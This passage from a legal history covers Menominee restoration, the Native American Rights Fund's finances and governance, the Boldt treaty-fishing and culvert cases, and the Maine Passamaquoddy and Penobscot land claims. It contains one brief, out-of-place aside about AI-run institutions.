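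In 1970 opponents formed DRUMS (Determination of Rights and Unity for Menominee Shareholders). Many were Menominee living in Chicago and Milwaukee, who could speak more freely than people whose jobs depended on the company. They marched to the state capital and protested at the bank. They also learned how to fight inside a corporation. In the Newberry Library's *Menominee Restoration*, campaigner Shirley Daly called proxies, which let one shareholder cast another's vote, "a White man's trick that we learned about." Most of the Menominee who voted wanted to dissolve the trust, but the bank's block of shares kept it going. DRUMS members then ran for the company's board, and The Nation credits them with undoing the company's worst land policies.

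Control of the company could not make the Menominee a tribe again in federal law, and a lawsuit probably couldn't either. In *Menominee Tribe v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court had ruled that the tribe kept its treaty rights to hunt and fish because the Termination Act did not clearly end them. But the act clearly ended federal supervision and services, and under *Lone Wolf* Congress had the power to do that. Ada Deer, a Menominee social worker and a leader of DRUMS, concluded that only another act of Congress could restore the tribe's federal status.

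Deer, who had attended the New Mexico summer program, moved to Washington to lobby, with legal help from the Fund and Joseph Preloznik, who ran the legal aid program Wisconsin Judicare. Preloznik and two Fund lawyers, Charles Wilkinson and Yvonne Knight, wrote a legal analysis of the restoration bill in 1973. The politics were also favorable, since President Nixon had rejected forced termination in 1970 and Melvin Laird, his former defense secretary, had once represented the Menominee in Congress. The House passed the bill with 404 votes in favor, according to a speech on the Bureau of Indian Affairs website, and Nixon signed it on December 22, 1973. The act restored the tribe's federal status and the protection of its land. Deer chaired the committee that carried it out, and members elected a new tribal legislature in 1979.

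NRDC's profile of Echohawk credits the Fund with successfully lobbying Congress for the act. That gives the lawyers too much credit, since the Menominee built the movement and took over the company before the bill passed. In ICT, Michael Chapman, a member of the tribal legislature, made a similar complaint about Deer's fame, arguing that popular accounts had forgotten James Washinawatok, an early leader of DRUMS, and many others. The Fund played a narrower role, providing lawyers who knew what federal recognition involved and could explain it to congressional staff, at a time when few lawyers anywhere could.

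Chapman also recalled the campaign's reasoning that if Congress could terminate the tribe, it could restore it. So the Menominee used the same plenary power that had nearly destroyed them to regain their status. But Herzberg wrote in 1978 that outsiders still owned thousands of acres, and the act covered no other terminated tribe.

### Who pays and who decides

The Fund's attorneys now handle more than 60 major cases at a time from offices in Boulder, Washington and Anchorage. The Native American Rights Fund's *Form 990* (2026), its latest tax filing, lists 78 employees. The 2025 staff list has 27 attorneys, not counting fellows, and gives a tribal affiliation for 16 of them, about two-thirds as many Native lawyers as Christopher and Hart could find in the entire country.

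Most cases take years. In one, four tribes accused the government of mismanaging their trust money. Settlement talks began in 2007, a court approved $59 million in 2021, and payments to more than 30,000 people began in 2023. Some still end badly. In 2015 the Fund sued over money that a land deal was supposed to produce for Arizona tribes, and in November 2025, after three rounds of written argument, a judge rejected its main claim.

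Few tribes could pay for this alone. In the year to September 30, 2025, the Fund spent $20.9 million, including $13.1 million on salaries and benefits, according to the Native American Rights Fund's *Independent Auditor's Report and Financial Statements* (2026). Its revenue was $29.3 million, including $8.6 million in investment gains. The public gave 43 percent of the remaining $20.7 million, foundations 38 percent and tribes 15 percent, while legal fees brought in less than 3 percent. The tribes' share was unusually high because one tribe had made a large three-year grant. In 2024 tribes gave $1.25 million, less than half as much.

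Outsiders therefore pay for most of the work, which raises an old worry about lawyers who litigate for a cause. Derrick Bell, who had worked on school desegregation for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, argued in *Serving Two Masters* (1976) that civil rights lawyers kept pressing for racial balance in schools, a goal they shared with their supporters, after many Black parents had come to care more about the quality of their children's schools. Echohawk's organization, which he describes as the national Indian legal defense fund, could have the same problem. A foundation that cares about rivers or voting rights may fund those cases and leave a dispute over a tribal court's power to grant a divorce to compete for the remaining money.

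There is some evidence of this pressure. Donors restricted how the Fund could use about 36 percent of their grants and gifts in 2025, and half in 2024. Native News Online's *Native American Rights Fund Gets $100K for Tribal Eco-Stewardship Legal Support* describes one such grant, to help tribes manage public land jointly with government agencies. The Fund said tribes often asked for that help, so the grant doesn't show that a donor changed the Fund's priorities. The Fund also still takes less fashionable cases. In 2025 it unsuccessfully defended a tribal court's jurisdiction over a divorce.

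The Fund also had $68 million in investments at the end of September 2025, more than three years' spending, so it could survive the loss of any one foundation. That was not true in 1970, when it depended mainly on the Ford Foundation. But staying independent requires finding thousands of small donors, which is expensive. Fundraising took 21 percent of the Fund's spending in 2025.

The Native American Rights Fund says Native people set its priorities. All thirteen directors are Native, and its clients are mostly tribal governments, which can reject their lawyers' advice. The board also includes people whose jobs make them hard for staff lawyers to pressure. The directors listed by the Fund in spring 2026 included the elected heads of the Osage Nation and the Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa, the attorney general of the Poarch Band of Creek Indians, and Michael Petoskey, a tribal judge who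 studied law at the University of New Mexico.

The answer is good but incomplete. The Fund chooses directors for their knowledge of Indian affairs and their tribal affiliations, so they do not formally represent the hundreds of tribes that its precedents bind. Relying more on tribal money would not necessarily fix this, because the tribes with the most to give are often those with successful casinos, and their interests can differ from those of a poor village in Alaska. Clients also have less control than they appear to if they cannot get another lawyer. A wealthy tribe that disagrees with the Fund can hire its own lawyers, but a poor tribe whose case the Fund declines may never get to court.

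## The Washington treaty fishing case

Some of the Native American Rights Fund's first clients were small tribes around Puget Sound, in Washington State. Five of them had about 1,300 members combined, and one of these, the Stillaguamish, had 94 members and no reservation. But treaties of 1854 and 1855 protected their right to fish. In 1974 a federal judge, George Boldt, ruled that those treaties entitled the tribes of western Washington to as much as half the salmon that could be caught without depleting the runs.

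Isaac Stevens, the first governor of Washington Territory, negotiated the treaties in a hurry. The tribes gave up millions of acres in return for small reservations, $207,500 and a promise that they could keep fishing. According to Broches's *Fish, Politics and Treaty Rights*, fishing was the only point that tribal leaders insisted on in the first talks. The treaties let them keep fishing at their "usual and accustomed grounds and stations," a right they would hold "in common with all citizens of the Territory."

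Nobody at the time needed to decide what "in common" meant. About 10,000 people lived in the area, three-quarters of them Indians, and the Indians caught most of the fish that settlers ate. Then canning made salmon a valuable export. The first cannery on Puget Sound opened in 1877, and by the end of the century non-Indian crews were catching huge numbers in salt water, before the fish reached the rivers where most tribes fished. The state restricted fishing in the rivers in the name of conservation. Because the tribes fished last, they bore much of the burden of letting enough fish through to spawn. In 1925 the legislature also declared steelhead, a seagoing trout, a game fish in fresh water, and the state later reserved it for sport anglers.

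### Arrests and a federal lawsuit

In the 1960s members of the Nisqually, Puyallup and other tribes began holding "fish-ins," where they set nets in defiance of state law and let officers arrest them, often in front of reporters. Billy Frank Jr., a Nisqually fisherman, was arrested more than fifty times by his own count, first in 1945, when he was 14. Judge Boldt found in *United States v. State of Washington* (1974) that officers also seized boats and nets and sometimes kept them for over a year without going to court. In two cases about the Puyallup River, the Supreme Court ruled that the state could restrict treaty fishing only as far as conservation required, and that it could not ban the Puyallup Tribe's nets outright. But the justices did not decide how many fish the tribes could take.

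In September 1970 police used tear gas to break up a fishing camp on the Puyallup River and arrested about 60 people. Stan Pitkin, the chief federal prosecutor for western Washington, was there, and he sued the state later that month. Judge Boldt complained in his opinion of "irresponsible demonstrations instigated by non-resident opportunists." But without the demonstrations, the federal government might have waited much longer to sue.

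The United States brought the suit partly as trustee for seven tribes, and seven more tribes joined it. Federal involvement helped because a state can claim immunity from many suits in federal court but not from one brought by the United States, and because the Justice Department could pay for years of research.

In the Hualapai case, federal lawyers had controlled the tribe's claim and handled parts of it badly. This time the tribes had their own lawyers, including David Getches of the Native American Rights Fund, and claimed as many fish as they needed. The federal government, their trustee, claimed only half the catch or what the tribes needed, whichever was less. The state's Department of Fisheries eventually proposed a third. Its Department of Game, which managed steelhead, offered no share, only the right to reach the old fishing places and fish there without a license. The federal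 position largely prevailed. In a 1978 order, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the federal government 30 minutes to argue the case and the tribes 15.

### What the tribes had understood

Under the canons of construction, Boldt had to read the treaties as the tribes had understood them. Much of the trial was therefore about conversations from almost 120 years earlier. The two sides prepared for three years, and Boldt heard nearly 50 witnesses in August and September 1973.

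The tribes' best starting point was the language used at the treaty councils. Stevens spoke English, and his interpreter, B. F. Shaw, put his words into Chinook Jargon, a trade language of about 300 words. Indian interpreters then translated the jargon into the tribes' own languages. Many of those present did not know the jargon, and it had no words for "citizens," "territory" or "regulations." George Gibbs, a lawyer who advised Stevens and probably wrote the phrase "in common with," also compiled a dictionary of the jargon, and Boldt found nothing in it that could have expressed a limit on the right to fish.

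This argument had a weakness, because a language with too few words to express a limit on fishing also had too few to express a fixed share of the catch. Boldt acknowledged that no evidence showed exactly how the Indians had understood the English words. Nobody had recorded the phrase Shaw used for the fishing clause.

The treaty commission's records were more useful because they showed what each side wanted and what Stevens had promised. In September 1854 he wrote to Washington that Congress could never have intended to exclude Indians "from their ancient fisheries." At the Point No Point council he told the tribes, "This paper secures your fish." The minutes contain no discussion of the phrase "in common with" and no sign that anyone warned the Indians that the treaties would restrict their fishing. At most, they may have learned that settlers would fish alongside them.

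The federal government's main expert was Barbara Lane, an anthropologist who had written reports on where each tribe had fished, how it caught fish and what it sold. Her *Background of Treaty Making in Western Washington* explains that the region had been one of the most densely populated parts of native North America north of Mexico because it was rich in food and its people used that food efficiently. Her reports also undercut the idea that treaty fishing meant only a few families catching their own food with old-fashioned gear. The Makah, on the coast, had grown wealthy by selling halibut and whale products, and Stevens had promised them kettles and fishing equipment. Boldt concluded that the treaties protected commercial fishing and did not limit the tribes to the methods of 1855.

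The state relied on another anthropologist, Carroll Riley. Boldt compared the two experts' fieldwork, research and conduct on the stand. He made allowance for the state's complaint that some of Lane's conclusions were "over formulated," but still found her more credible than Riley wherever they differed significantly. That finding strengthened the tribes' position for years, because appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact.

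Members of the Yakama Nation testified about what their elders had told them of the treaty council. Boldt accepted their account as "reasonable and credible," and the state offered nothing to contradict it. Based partly on this testimony, he found that American negotiators had promised the Yakama that they could keep fishing forever as they always had, and that the Yakama had relied on the promise. The Supreme Court quoted that finding in 1979.

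### How the court reached 50 percent

None of this evidence specified each side's share of the fish, so Boldt turned to English dictionaries from the period, reasoning that Stevens's commissioners had used words in their ordinary sense. The 1828 and 1862 editions of Webster's defined "common" as "belonging equally to more than one, or to many indefinitely." Boldt concluded that fishing "in common" meant sharing the opportunity equally, so that each side could take up to 50 percent of the available fish.

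The English dictionary Boldt used to interpret the treaty was arguably the source of the limit on the tribes' right, rather than of the right itself. He had found that the Indians did not understand "in common" as restricting them, which would support the tribes' claim to everything they needed.

Boldt divided the fish equally between two groups, the treaty tribes and everyone else, rather than among individual fishermen. According to state estimates, western Washington had 794 Indian fishermen, 6,600 other commercial fishermen and 283,650 sport fishermen. If each had an equal claim, the Indians would have been entitled to less than 0.3 percent of the catch.

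In *Washington v. Washington State Commercial Passenger Fishing Vessel Association* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the division by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that the treaties were made with tribes, so the right belonged to the tribes as groups. He also noted that the United States had used the words "in common with" in fishing treaties with Britain, one of them signed only months before the first Washington treaty. The State Department, he added, had read those words as giving each country an equal share.

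Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, thought the treaties guaranteed only access to the old fishing places. The tribes also had an exclusive right to fish on their reservations, and nobody thought this entitled them to every fish that passed through. So he saw no reason why a shared right to fish elsewhere should entitle them to half. His reading of the text was reasonable, but access alone would have been worth very little to a few hundred Indians with nets, competing against thousands of boats that reached the fish first.

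The calculation starts with the size of each run, meaning the fish of one species returning to one river system. Suppose 100,000 coho salmon return to a river and biologists want 40,000 to spawn, which leaves 60,000 to catch. Suppose tribal members also catch 4,000 on their reservation and another 2,000 elsewhere for ceremonies and their own meals. Boldt left both catches out of the division because he thought the tribes were entitled to them anyway. The Supreme Court ruled that both counted toward the tribes' half.

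| | Boldt, 1974 | Supreme Court, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Fish returning | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Left to spawn | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Tribal catch outside the division | 6,000 | 0 |
| Fish to divide | 54,000 | 60,000 |
| Each side's share | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Tribes' total catch | 33,000 | 30,000 |

The justices ruled that salmon caught off the coast by non-Indian Washington residents also count toward the non-Indian share if the fish belong to a run that was heading for tribal fishing grounds. If those boats had caught 10,000 of this run before it came in, there would be 70,000 fish to divide. Each side could take 35,000, but non-Indians would have only 25,000 left to catch. The division did not cover fish caught by Canadian boats, which at the time of the trial were taking an estimated 65 percent of Puget Sound's Chinook salmon.

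The Supreme Court also made clear that 50 percent was a maximum. It wrote that the tribes were entitled to as many fish as they needed for a livelihood, "that is to say, a moderate living," and no more. In the example, if 20,000 fish were enough, a judge could reduce the tribes' share to that number and leave 40,000 for everyone else. The justices said this might happen if a tribe dwindled to a few members or found other sources of income. The standard is vague, and a tribe that prospers could in principle lose part of its treaty right, which is a strange condition to put on property. But the state does not seem to have persuaded any court since then to cut the tribes' share for this reason.

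### Running the fishery together

Between 1974 and 1979 the state's supreme court barred the fisheries department from carrying out the ruling, and Boldt's court had to manage much of the fishery itself. Richard Whitney, a scientist, was Boldt's technical adviser throughout those years. *The Boldt Decision* (Winkel, 2010) describes the period as a difficult phase.

Setting a percentage was not enough, because the number of fish each side could take also depended on two estimates that changed every year, the size of each run and the number of fish needed to spawn. In the example, raising the spawning target from 40,000 to 50,000 would reduce each side's share by 5,000 fish. A tribe without its own biologists would have to accept whatever figures the state gave it. Before the trial, federal biologists had discussed run forecasts with the Muckleshoot without ever giving the tribe the numbers.

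Boldt therefore allowed a tribe to regulate its own members' fishing, instead of the state, if it had a competent government, trained enforcement officers, an official membership roll and access to "well qualified experts in fishery science and management." The tribe also had to report its catch, discuss its rules with the state before adopting them and let state officials monitor its fishing outside the reservation. Two tribes met nearly all the conditions immediately. The Quinault had regulated their river fisheries since 1916 and already employed fisheries scientists, and the Yakama had a fish and wildlife committee with an annual budget of more than $400,000.

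Other tribes had to build this capacity. They set up the Northwest Indian Fisheries Commission, which supplied scientists to member tribes, and Billy Frank Jr. led it for about three decades. Under a plan the court adopted in 1985, state and tribal biologists now work out run forecasts and spawning targets together, and the two sides negotiate fishing seasons each spring. If they can't agree, they can go back to court, because Boldt kept the case open.

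Boldt's order greatly increased the tribes' share of the catch. The U.S. Supreme Court put that share at about 2 percent of the area's salmon and trout in 1974, before the order took effect. Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organization, gives 5 percent of the salmon for the years up to the early 1970s. By 1984 the tribes' share was about 49 percent. Much of the increase came out of the catch of non-Indian commercial fishermen. They had a real grievance, though partly against the state, which for years had not limited how many people could fish for salmon commercially.

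### The culverts case

The 1970 complaint had also claimed that the state was damaging the tribes' fishery by allowing logging and pollution to ruin the streams. Boldt set this claim aside for a later trial. In 1980 another judge, William Orrick, ruled on it in a second phase of *United States v. State of Washington*. He held that the tribes' share included hatchery fish, and that the treaties implied a right to have salmon habitat protected from man-made damage. In 1985 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the hatchery ruling but threw out the habitat ruling because the judges thought it too general and wanted a specific dispute.

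In 2001 the tribes returned to court over the culverts that carry streams under state highways. A badly designed culvert can stop salmon from swimming upstream to spawn. The state transportation department's *Federal court injunction for fish passage* records that 21 tribes asked the court to find that the treaties created a duty to preserve fish runs. Judge Ricardo Martinez ruled in their favor, and in March 2013 he ordered the state to fix culverts that block 200 meters or more of habitat. The state had until 2030 to reopen 90 percent of the habitat that its highway culverts blocked.

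The state argued that federal officials had approved its culvert designs. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2016 that the federal government could not give away the tribes' treaty rights through carelessness. In 1979 the "moderate living" standard had limited how many fish the tribes could take, but the Ninth Circuit used it in their favor. It inferred from the treaties a promise that there would always be enough fish to provide that living, so the state could not keep building and maintaining barriers that destroyed the runs.

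The Supreme Court split four to four in 2018, after Justice Anthony Kennedy stepped aside because he had taken part in an earlier phase of the case as an appeals judge. A tie leaves the lower court's decision in place but sets no national precedent. Washington therefore has to fix its culverts, but a state outside the Ninth Circuit could still argue that a similar treaty imposes no such duty.

The state has made real progress but will probably miss its deadline. By June 2024 it had corrected 146 culverts and reopened half the blocked habitat, according to Millar (2024), then the state's transportation secretary. A year later it had corrected 176 culverts and reopened 655 miles of stream, about 55 percent of the habitat (WSDOT 2025). To reach 90 percent by the end of 2030, it would have to reopen more than 6 percent of the habitat each year. Recent repairs have also opened less habitat, averaging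 under three miles each for the last 30 compared with nearly four for the first 146. The Planet Magazine's *Culverts to Corridors* later counted 200 repairs and reports that the state expects to finish 150 more between 2031 and 2033.

Some of the remaining projects are hard to justify on their own. The Daily World's *Costly salmon recovery effort heads toward mediation* describes a culvert in Port Angeles that could cost $100 million to replace and might require tearing down a motel. Replacing it would bring almost no benefit, because a city-owned concrete slab blocked the stream farther down. The injunction covers only the state's culverts, a few hundred of the 18,000 to 20,000 barriers to fish in Washington. The state and the tribes were expected to negotiate over the deadline and possible alternatives to the least useful repairs.

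Culverts are also only one cause of the decline in salmon, along with dams, development, warmer water and fishing elsewhere. Any decline in a run reduces the catch by a larger percentage, because the fish needed for spawning are set aside before the rest are divided. If the run in the example fell by 55 percent, from 100,000 fish to 45,000, only 5,000 would be left to divide, and the tribes' share would fall by more than 90 percent, from 30,000 to 2,500. Puget Sound Chinook have been on the federal list of threatened species since 1999, and The Planet Magazine reports that the tribes' harvests are still below their historic levels.

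## The Maine land claims and the Oneida cases

Two tribes in Maine, the Passamaquoddy and the Penobscot, won by arguing that their treaties had never been valid, whereas the tribes of western Washington won by asking a federal court to enforce theirs. The Maine tribes claimed as much as 12.5 million acres, about two-thirds of the state, and Congress settled the claim in 1980 for $81.5 million.

By the early 1970s the reservations in Maine covered only about 22,000 acres. Kotlowski's *Out of the Woods* (2006), a history of the claims, puts income per person there at $700 a year, a third of the figure for other Mainers. The federal government had almost nothing to do with the tribes. Maine ran their affairs, held their money and did not let them vote in state elections until 1967.

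### The treaty in the shoebox

In 1957 John Stevens, a Passamaquoddy leader, obtained a copy of a 1794 treaty between his tribe and Massachusetts, which then included Maine. It came from a shoebox that belonged to his wife's great-aunt, according to Kevin (2022) in *Down East* magazine, or from an elder's attic, according to Girouard (2012) in *The Original Meaning and Intent of the Maine Indian Land Claims*. Under the treaty, the tribe kept 23,000 acres and gave up its claims to all other land in Massachusetts. By the 1960s it had lost about 6,000 of the 23,000 acres.

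In 1964 William Plaisted, who owned tourist cabins, started building on a lot he said he had won in a poker game. The Passamaquoddy believed the lot was theirs. They complained to the governor without success, so about 75 of them blocked the site, and police arrested several. Don Gellers, an attorney in nearby Eastport, was the only local lawyer willing to represent them, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Legacy of the Land Claims* (2005). Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, and Gellers began work on a suit over the missing 6,000 acres.

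The state controlled the trust fund that held the tribe's money, so to get paid, Gellers first had to ask state officials to release some of it for a lawsuit about the state's own conduct. He appeared before them three times. The attorney general advised that there was no real dispute, but they finally let the tribe spend $3,000. Federal officials had long held a similar veto over the lawyers of tribes in the West.

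Maine's immunity made it hard for Gellers to sue the state, so in March 1968 he sued Massachusetts instead. Within days police raided his house and arrested him over six marijuana cigarettes. A jury convicted him of a felony in 1969, and he lost his law license. He moved to Israel rather than serve a sentence of two to four years.

Many people in Maine suspected that officials had wanted to stop the lawsuit. In 2020 Governor Janet Mills pardoned Gellers, who had died in 2014, and wrote that she found "merit" in that suspicion. Her office's *Governor Mills Issues Posthumous Pardon for Former Passamaquoddy Advocate Donald Gellers* gives her reasons. The state's most senior law officers had handled a minor drug case themselves. A houseguest who actually had the cigarettes on him lost only his $500 bail. The state used the conviction to disbar Gellers but never tried to stop him from leaving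 or to bring him back. The evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all of it.

### Tom Tureen's reading of a 1790 law

Tom Tureen had worked for Gellers as a student in the summer of 1967. He returned in 1969 as a legal aid lawyer and spent his first months on divorces and unpaid bills. In Colin Woodard's *Unsettled*, a newspaper series on the tribe, Tureen recalls wondering why the Bureau of Indian Affairs provided schools, clinics and other services to tribes in the West but not to the Passamaquoddy. The question led him to the Nonintercourse Act of 1790.

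Congress had passed the act to keep settlers and states from provoking conflict on the frontier by taking Indian land. It voids any purchase of land from "any Indian nation or tribe of Indians" without federal approval. Officials had always assumed that it did not cover tribes in the original thirteen states, which had handled their own dealings with tribes since colonial times. Tureen found no such exception in the wording, and no sign that Congress had ever approved the treaty of 1794.

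This enlarged the case. Gellers had accused Maine of breaking the treaty, so the tribe could win at most the missing 6,000 acres or their value. Tureen argued that the treaty had no legal effect and that the tribe therefore still owned everything it had signed away. He and a law student, Francis O'Toole, published the legal groundwork in the *Maine Law Review* in 1971, but the article did not mention how much land was at stake.

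Gellers met the tribe that May and proposed to direct the case from Israel. The tribe dismissed him and kept his files. Stevens, who had hired him, told Woodard that firing him was "the worst thing I ever did."

Archibald Cox, the Harvard law professor who had been the first Watergate special prosecutor, later joined the tribes' legal team. In a letter of 1977, which the Maine legislature's library published as *Maine Indian Land Claims*, he laid out the whole argument. It had five steps:

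1. A tribe holds aboriginal title to land that it has long occupied, as the Supreme Court ruled in the Hualapai case.
2. Under the Nonintercourse Act, any transfer of a tribe's land without federal approval is void from the start.
3. The act protects every tribe, including those that the federal government has never formally recognized and those in the original thirteen states.
4. In 1790 the Passamaquoddy and Penobscot still held between five and ten million acres. They lost all but about 20,000 of them in later deals that the federal government did not approve.
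5. State time limits, and other defenses that rely on the tribes' delay in suing, do not apply to a claim under the act.

It followed that the tribes still owned the land, and that the people and companies using it were trespassers.

Experienced lawyers thought this was absurd. Tureen tried to recruit Arthur Lazarus, a Washington attorney who had brought many cases before the Indian Claims Commission. The Commission paid only what land had been worth when the tribe lost it, so Lazarus estimated that the claim would bring in about $300,000 there, less than it would cost to litigate. When Tureen replied that he was not planning to go to the Commission, Lazarus told him he was dreaming.

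Tureen worried that opponents could "pick off" an attorney who worked alone, as they arguably had with Gellers, so he brought in the Native American Rights Fund and Hogan & Hartson, a large Washington firm that worked without charge. The Fund later put him on its payroll.

### Why the tribe sued the Interior Department

Tureen also faced state immunity, but the United States could sue Maine, as it had sued Washington over fishing. Delay would also be less of a problem in a federal suit, because time limits and similar defenses do not usually apply to the federal government. The tribe therefore needed the Justice Department to sue Maine on its behalf.

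In November 1971 the lawyers discovered that the United States had only until July 18, 1972, to seek damages for old trespasses on Indian land, under a deadline Congress had set in 1966. On February 22 the two Passamaquoddy governors wrote to Louis Bruce, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, asking the government to sue on the tribe's behalf. Bruce was in favor, but his superiors at the Interior Department did nothing, even after Maine's governor, both of its senators and both of its congressmen said publicly that the tribe deserved its day in court. Tureen later heard secondhand that an Interior official had remarked that the deadline was about to pass and that no court had ever ordered the government to sue on anyone's behalf.

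The official was probably right about the precedents. But Stuart Ross, one of the Hogan & Hartson lawyers, saw that the deadline itself might persuade a judge to act. If the judge took the usual time to decide whether the tribe had a right to federal help, the right would be worthless by the time he ruled. So on June 2, 1972, with 46 days left, the tribe sued Rogers Morton, the Secretary of the Interior. It asked the court to declare that the Nonintercourse Act protected the Passamaquoddy and, in the meantime, to order the government to sue Maine to preserve the claim.

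Judge Edward Gignoux told the government to explain its refusal to sue. Interior's lawyers answered that the United States had no treaty or trust relationship with the Passamaquoddy, and that the tribe should look elsewhere for help. They acknowledged that refusing might keep the claim out of federal court for good. Gignoux ordered the government to sue, and it filed a claim against Maine for $150 million. The Penobscot council had voted 10 to 2 to follow the Passamaquoddy, and the Justice Department filed a second suit for them one day before the deadline. According to Kevin, John Paterson, then a lawyer in the Maine attorney general's office, later wrote that no other federal court seemed to have ever issued such an order.

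Gignoux put both suits on hold while he decided what the government owed the tribe. In 1975 he ruled that the act covered the Passamaquoddy and created a trust relationship. The First Circuit, the appeals court for New England, agreed that December in *Joint Tribal Council of the Passamaquoddy Tribe v. Rogers C. B. Morton*. Its opinion relies mostly on the word "any" in the act. The judges saw nothing in the act that excluded a genuine tribe just because the federal government had ignored it.

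Maine's long involvement with the Passamaquoddy ended up helping the tribe. Since 1820 the state had passed about 350 laws on the Passamaquoddy, including 54 on relief for the poor and 15 on legal representation. The state's lawyers argued that Congress had left the tribe in Maine's care. The judges answered that state help does not cancel federal protection, and noted that Maine had always treated the Passamaquoddy as a tribe and that nobody in the case disputed that they were one.

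Other eastern tribes could not count on that concession. In 1976 the Wampanoag of Mashpee, on Cape Cod, sued under the same act for 16,000 acres. The defendants denied that the Mashpee were a tribe. In 1978 a federal jury agreed with the defendants, so the Mashpee lost without a ruling on whether the land sales had been legal. Kotlowski thinks the jury underestimated how continuous the community's history was.

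The First Circuit also left open whether the act voided the treaty of 1794 and whether the government had to continue its suit against Maine. No court ever ruled on who owned the land.

### How a pending lawsuit forced Maine to negotiate

For four years few people in Maine paid attention. Tureen offered to negotiate after the 1975 rulings, but state officials were not interested. Great Northern Paper, which owned 2 million acres in the claim area, told him it didn't see how the case affected the company. Neither Maine nor the federal government asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the decision became final in March 1976.

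Maine officials began to take the claim seriously when it disrupted public borrowing. A town borrows money by selling bonds and repays them from property taxes, and investors want a lawyer's assurance that the town has the power to collect those taxes. If the land in a town might belong to a tribe, no careful lawyer can give that assurance. For this reason, the paper-mill town of Millinocket could not borrow $1 million in 1976. Then a $27 million bond issue for local governments, schools and hospitals collapsed. The claim also affected mortgages and land sales. Governor James Longley, who had told Tureen that the claim was not serious, phoned him at four in the morning, screaming that he was going to Washington to fix it.

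About 350,000 people lived in the claim area, and one estimate valued the land at $25 billion. The tribes had leverage without having won any of the land, because doubt about the titles was enough to stop ordinary business. That leverage depended on Maine's towns, banks and paper companies needing clear titles under the same property law that the tribes invoked. Institutions run by AI systems might not depend in this way on the law that humans invoke.

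Maine's lawyers had a case. They argued that the tribes had lost much of the territory before 1790 and had been too few to occupy all of it. They later added that a colonial governor of Massachusetts had conquered both tribes in 1759. Their best argument was probably that Congress knew about the treaties when it admitted Maine to the Union in 1820, and so had approved them. If a court had accepted this, it would have defeated most of the claim, but not the part based on Maine's purchase of four Penobscot townships in 1833. The Interior and Justice Departments examined these arguments and concluded that the tribes had valid claims to between five and ten million acres.

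Congress was the greater danger to the tribes. Its plenary power let it approve the old deals retroactively, and in March 1977 Maine's congressional delegation introduced a bill to do that. Cox doubted the bill was constitutional but recognized that it would end the claim to the land if the courts upheld it. The bill did not advance because the chairmen of the relevant committees refused to hold hearings. One of them, Senator James Abourezk of South Dakota, was a consistent ally of the tribes.

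The tribes also made their claim less frightening by offering, early in 1977, to drop it against homeowners and other small owners in return for payment from the government. That left only the state and a few big landowners, mostly paper companies, and about 80 percent of the claim area was uninhabited anyway. The Justice Department said it would sue for the remaining land, between five and eight million acres of forest, if the two sides did not settle.

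President Carter first asked William Gunter, a retired judge from Georgia, to propose terms. Gunter suggested $25 million and 100,000 acres, plus an option to buy more land. He also recommended that Congress extinguish the tribes' claims if they refused the terms, and the tribes objected strongly. A 1978 White House plan offered $25 million from the federal government, $25.5 million from the state and the right to buy 300,000 acres from large landowners at $5 an acre. Senator William Hathaway of Maine supported it. His opponent, William Cohen, attacked him for it in television advertisements and won the seat easily.

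The tribes' position improved in 1979, when Maine's highest court ruled in *State v. Dana* that the state's arson law did not apply on Indian land. Maine now risked losing authority over the reservations as well as land. The final settlement solved the political problem by having the federal government pay for everything.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Land for the Passamaquoddy | $26.8 million |
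| Land for the Penobscot | $26.8 million |
| Trust fund for the Passamaquoddy | $13.5 million |
| Trust fund for the Penobscot | $13.5 million |
| Land for the Houlton Band of Maliseets, a smaller tribe | $0.9 million |
| Total | $81.5 million |

The money for land was meant to buy about 300,000 acres, more than 13 times what the tribes had left but only 2.4 percent of what they had claimed. The whole settlement came to about $6.50 for each acre given up. Many tribal officials had never expected a court to return millions of acres where so many other people lived. *The Eastern Indian Land Claims*, a Native American Rights Fund newsletter article, called the settlement "far and away the greatest Indian victory of its kind."

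### What the Maine tribes gave up

Once the money was agreed, the hardest issue was who would govern the tribes' land. Longley had said he would not accept a "nation within a nation." Under the settlement, the Passamaquoddy and Penobscot agreed to obey most state laws and took on a status much like a town's. They kept authority over what the settlement called "internal tribal matters," which included small claims and some minor crimes by their own members. Most federally recognized tribes have much more power.

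The most damaging concession was a short clause in the federal act. It says that no later federal law for the benefit of Indians applies in Maine if it would interfere with state law, unless Congress specifically names Maine. Paterson, who negotiated for the state, told the Bangor Daily News that the clause was his doing. Friederichs, Van Zyl-Chavarro and Bertino (2017), in *The Drafting and Enactment of the Maine Indian Claims Settlement Act*, found no document in the congressional archives explaining it. Someone added it to the bill only days before the final votes, and Congress never discussed it. Eight years later Congress passed a law allowing tribes to run casinos, and in 1995 a federal judge ruled that this law did not apply to the tribes in Maine.

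Paterson, unsympathetic, said the tribes' negotiators "understood every word, comma and period." But three Penobscot negotiators told Girouard that their advisers had urged them to finish before Carter left office, because they expected Ronald Reagan to veto the deal. Both sides knew the text was ambiguous, and the Penobscot believed they could amend it as problems came up. The tribes and the state created a joint commission to deal with disputes, but Maine's courts have had the last word on many of them. In 2001, for example, the state's highest court ruled that Maine's public-records law applied to some tribal documents.

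These accounts are compatible. The tribes' lawyers were good and presumably read the clause, but nobody in 1980 could know which federal laws it would exclude. The tribes were also in a weak position to refuse, since their claim would be worth nothing if Congress lost patience.

Efforts to change the terms have mostly stalled. In 2023 the state legislature passed a bill to give the tribes the benefit of many federal laws enacted since 1980, but Governor Mills vetoed it and the House failed to override her. She has accepted narrower changes, including one that expanded the power of Penobscot and Passamaquoddy courts to prosecute domestic violence. In January 2026 she allowed a bill to become law that gave Maine's tribes the exclusive right to run online casino games in the state. Legislators carried a new bill on access to federal laws over into their 2026 session.

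### The Oneida go to the Supreme Court twice

While the Maine tribes negotiated, the Oneida of New York were testing the same theory in court. In 1795 New York had bought most of their remaining land without the federal approval that the Nonintercourse Act required. The Oneida eventually claimed more than 250,000 acres. They got around state immunity differently, by suing two counties, which don't share it. They also kept the first case small, asking in 1970 for two years' rent on about 870 acres that the counties themselves were using.

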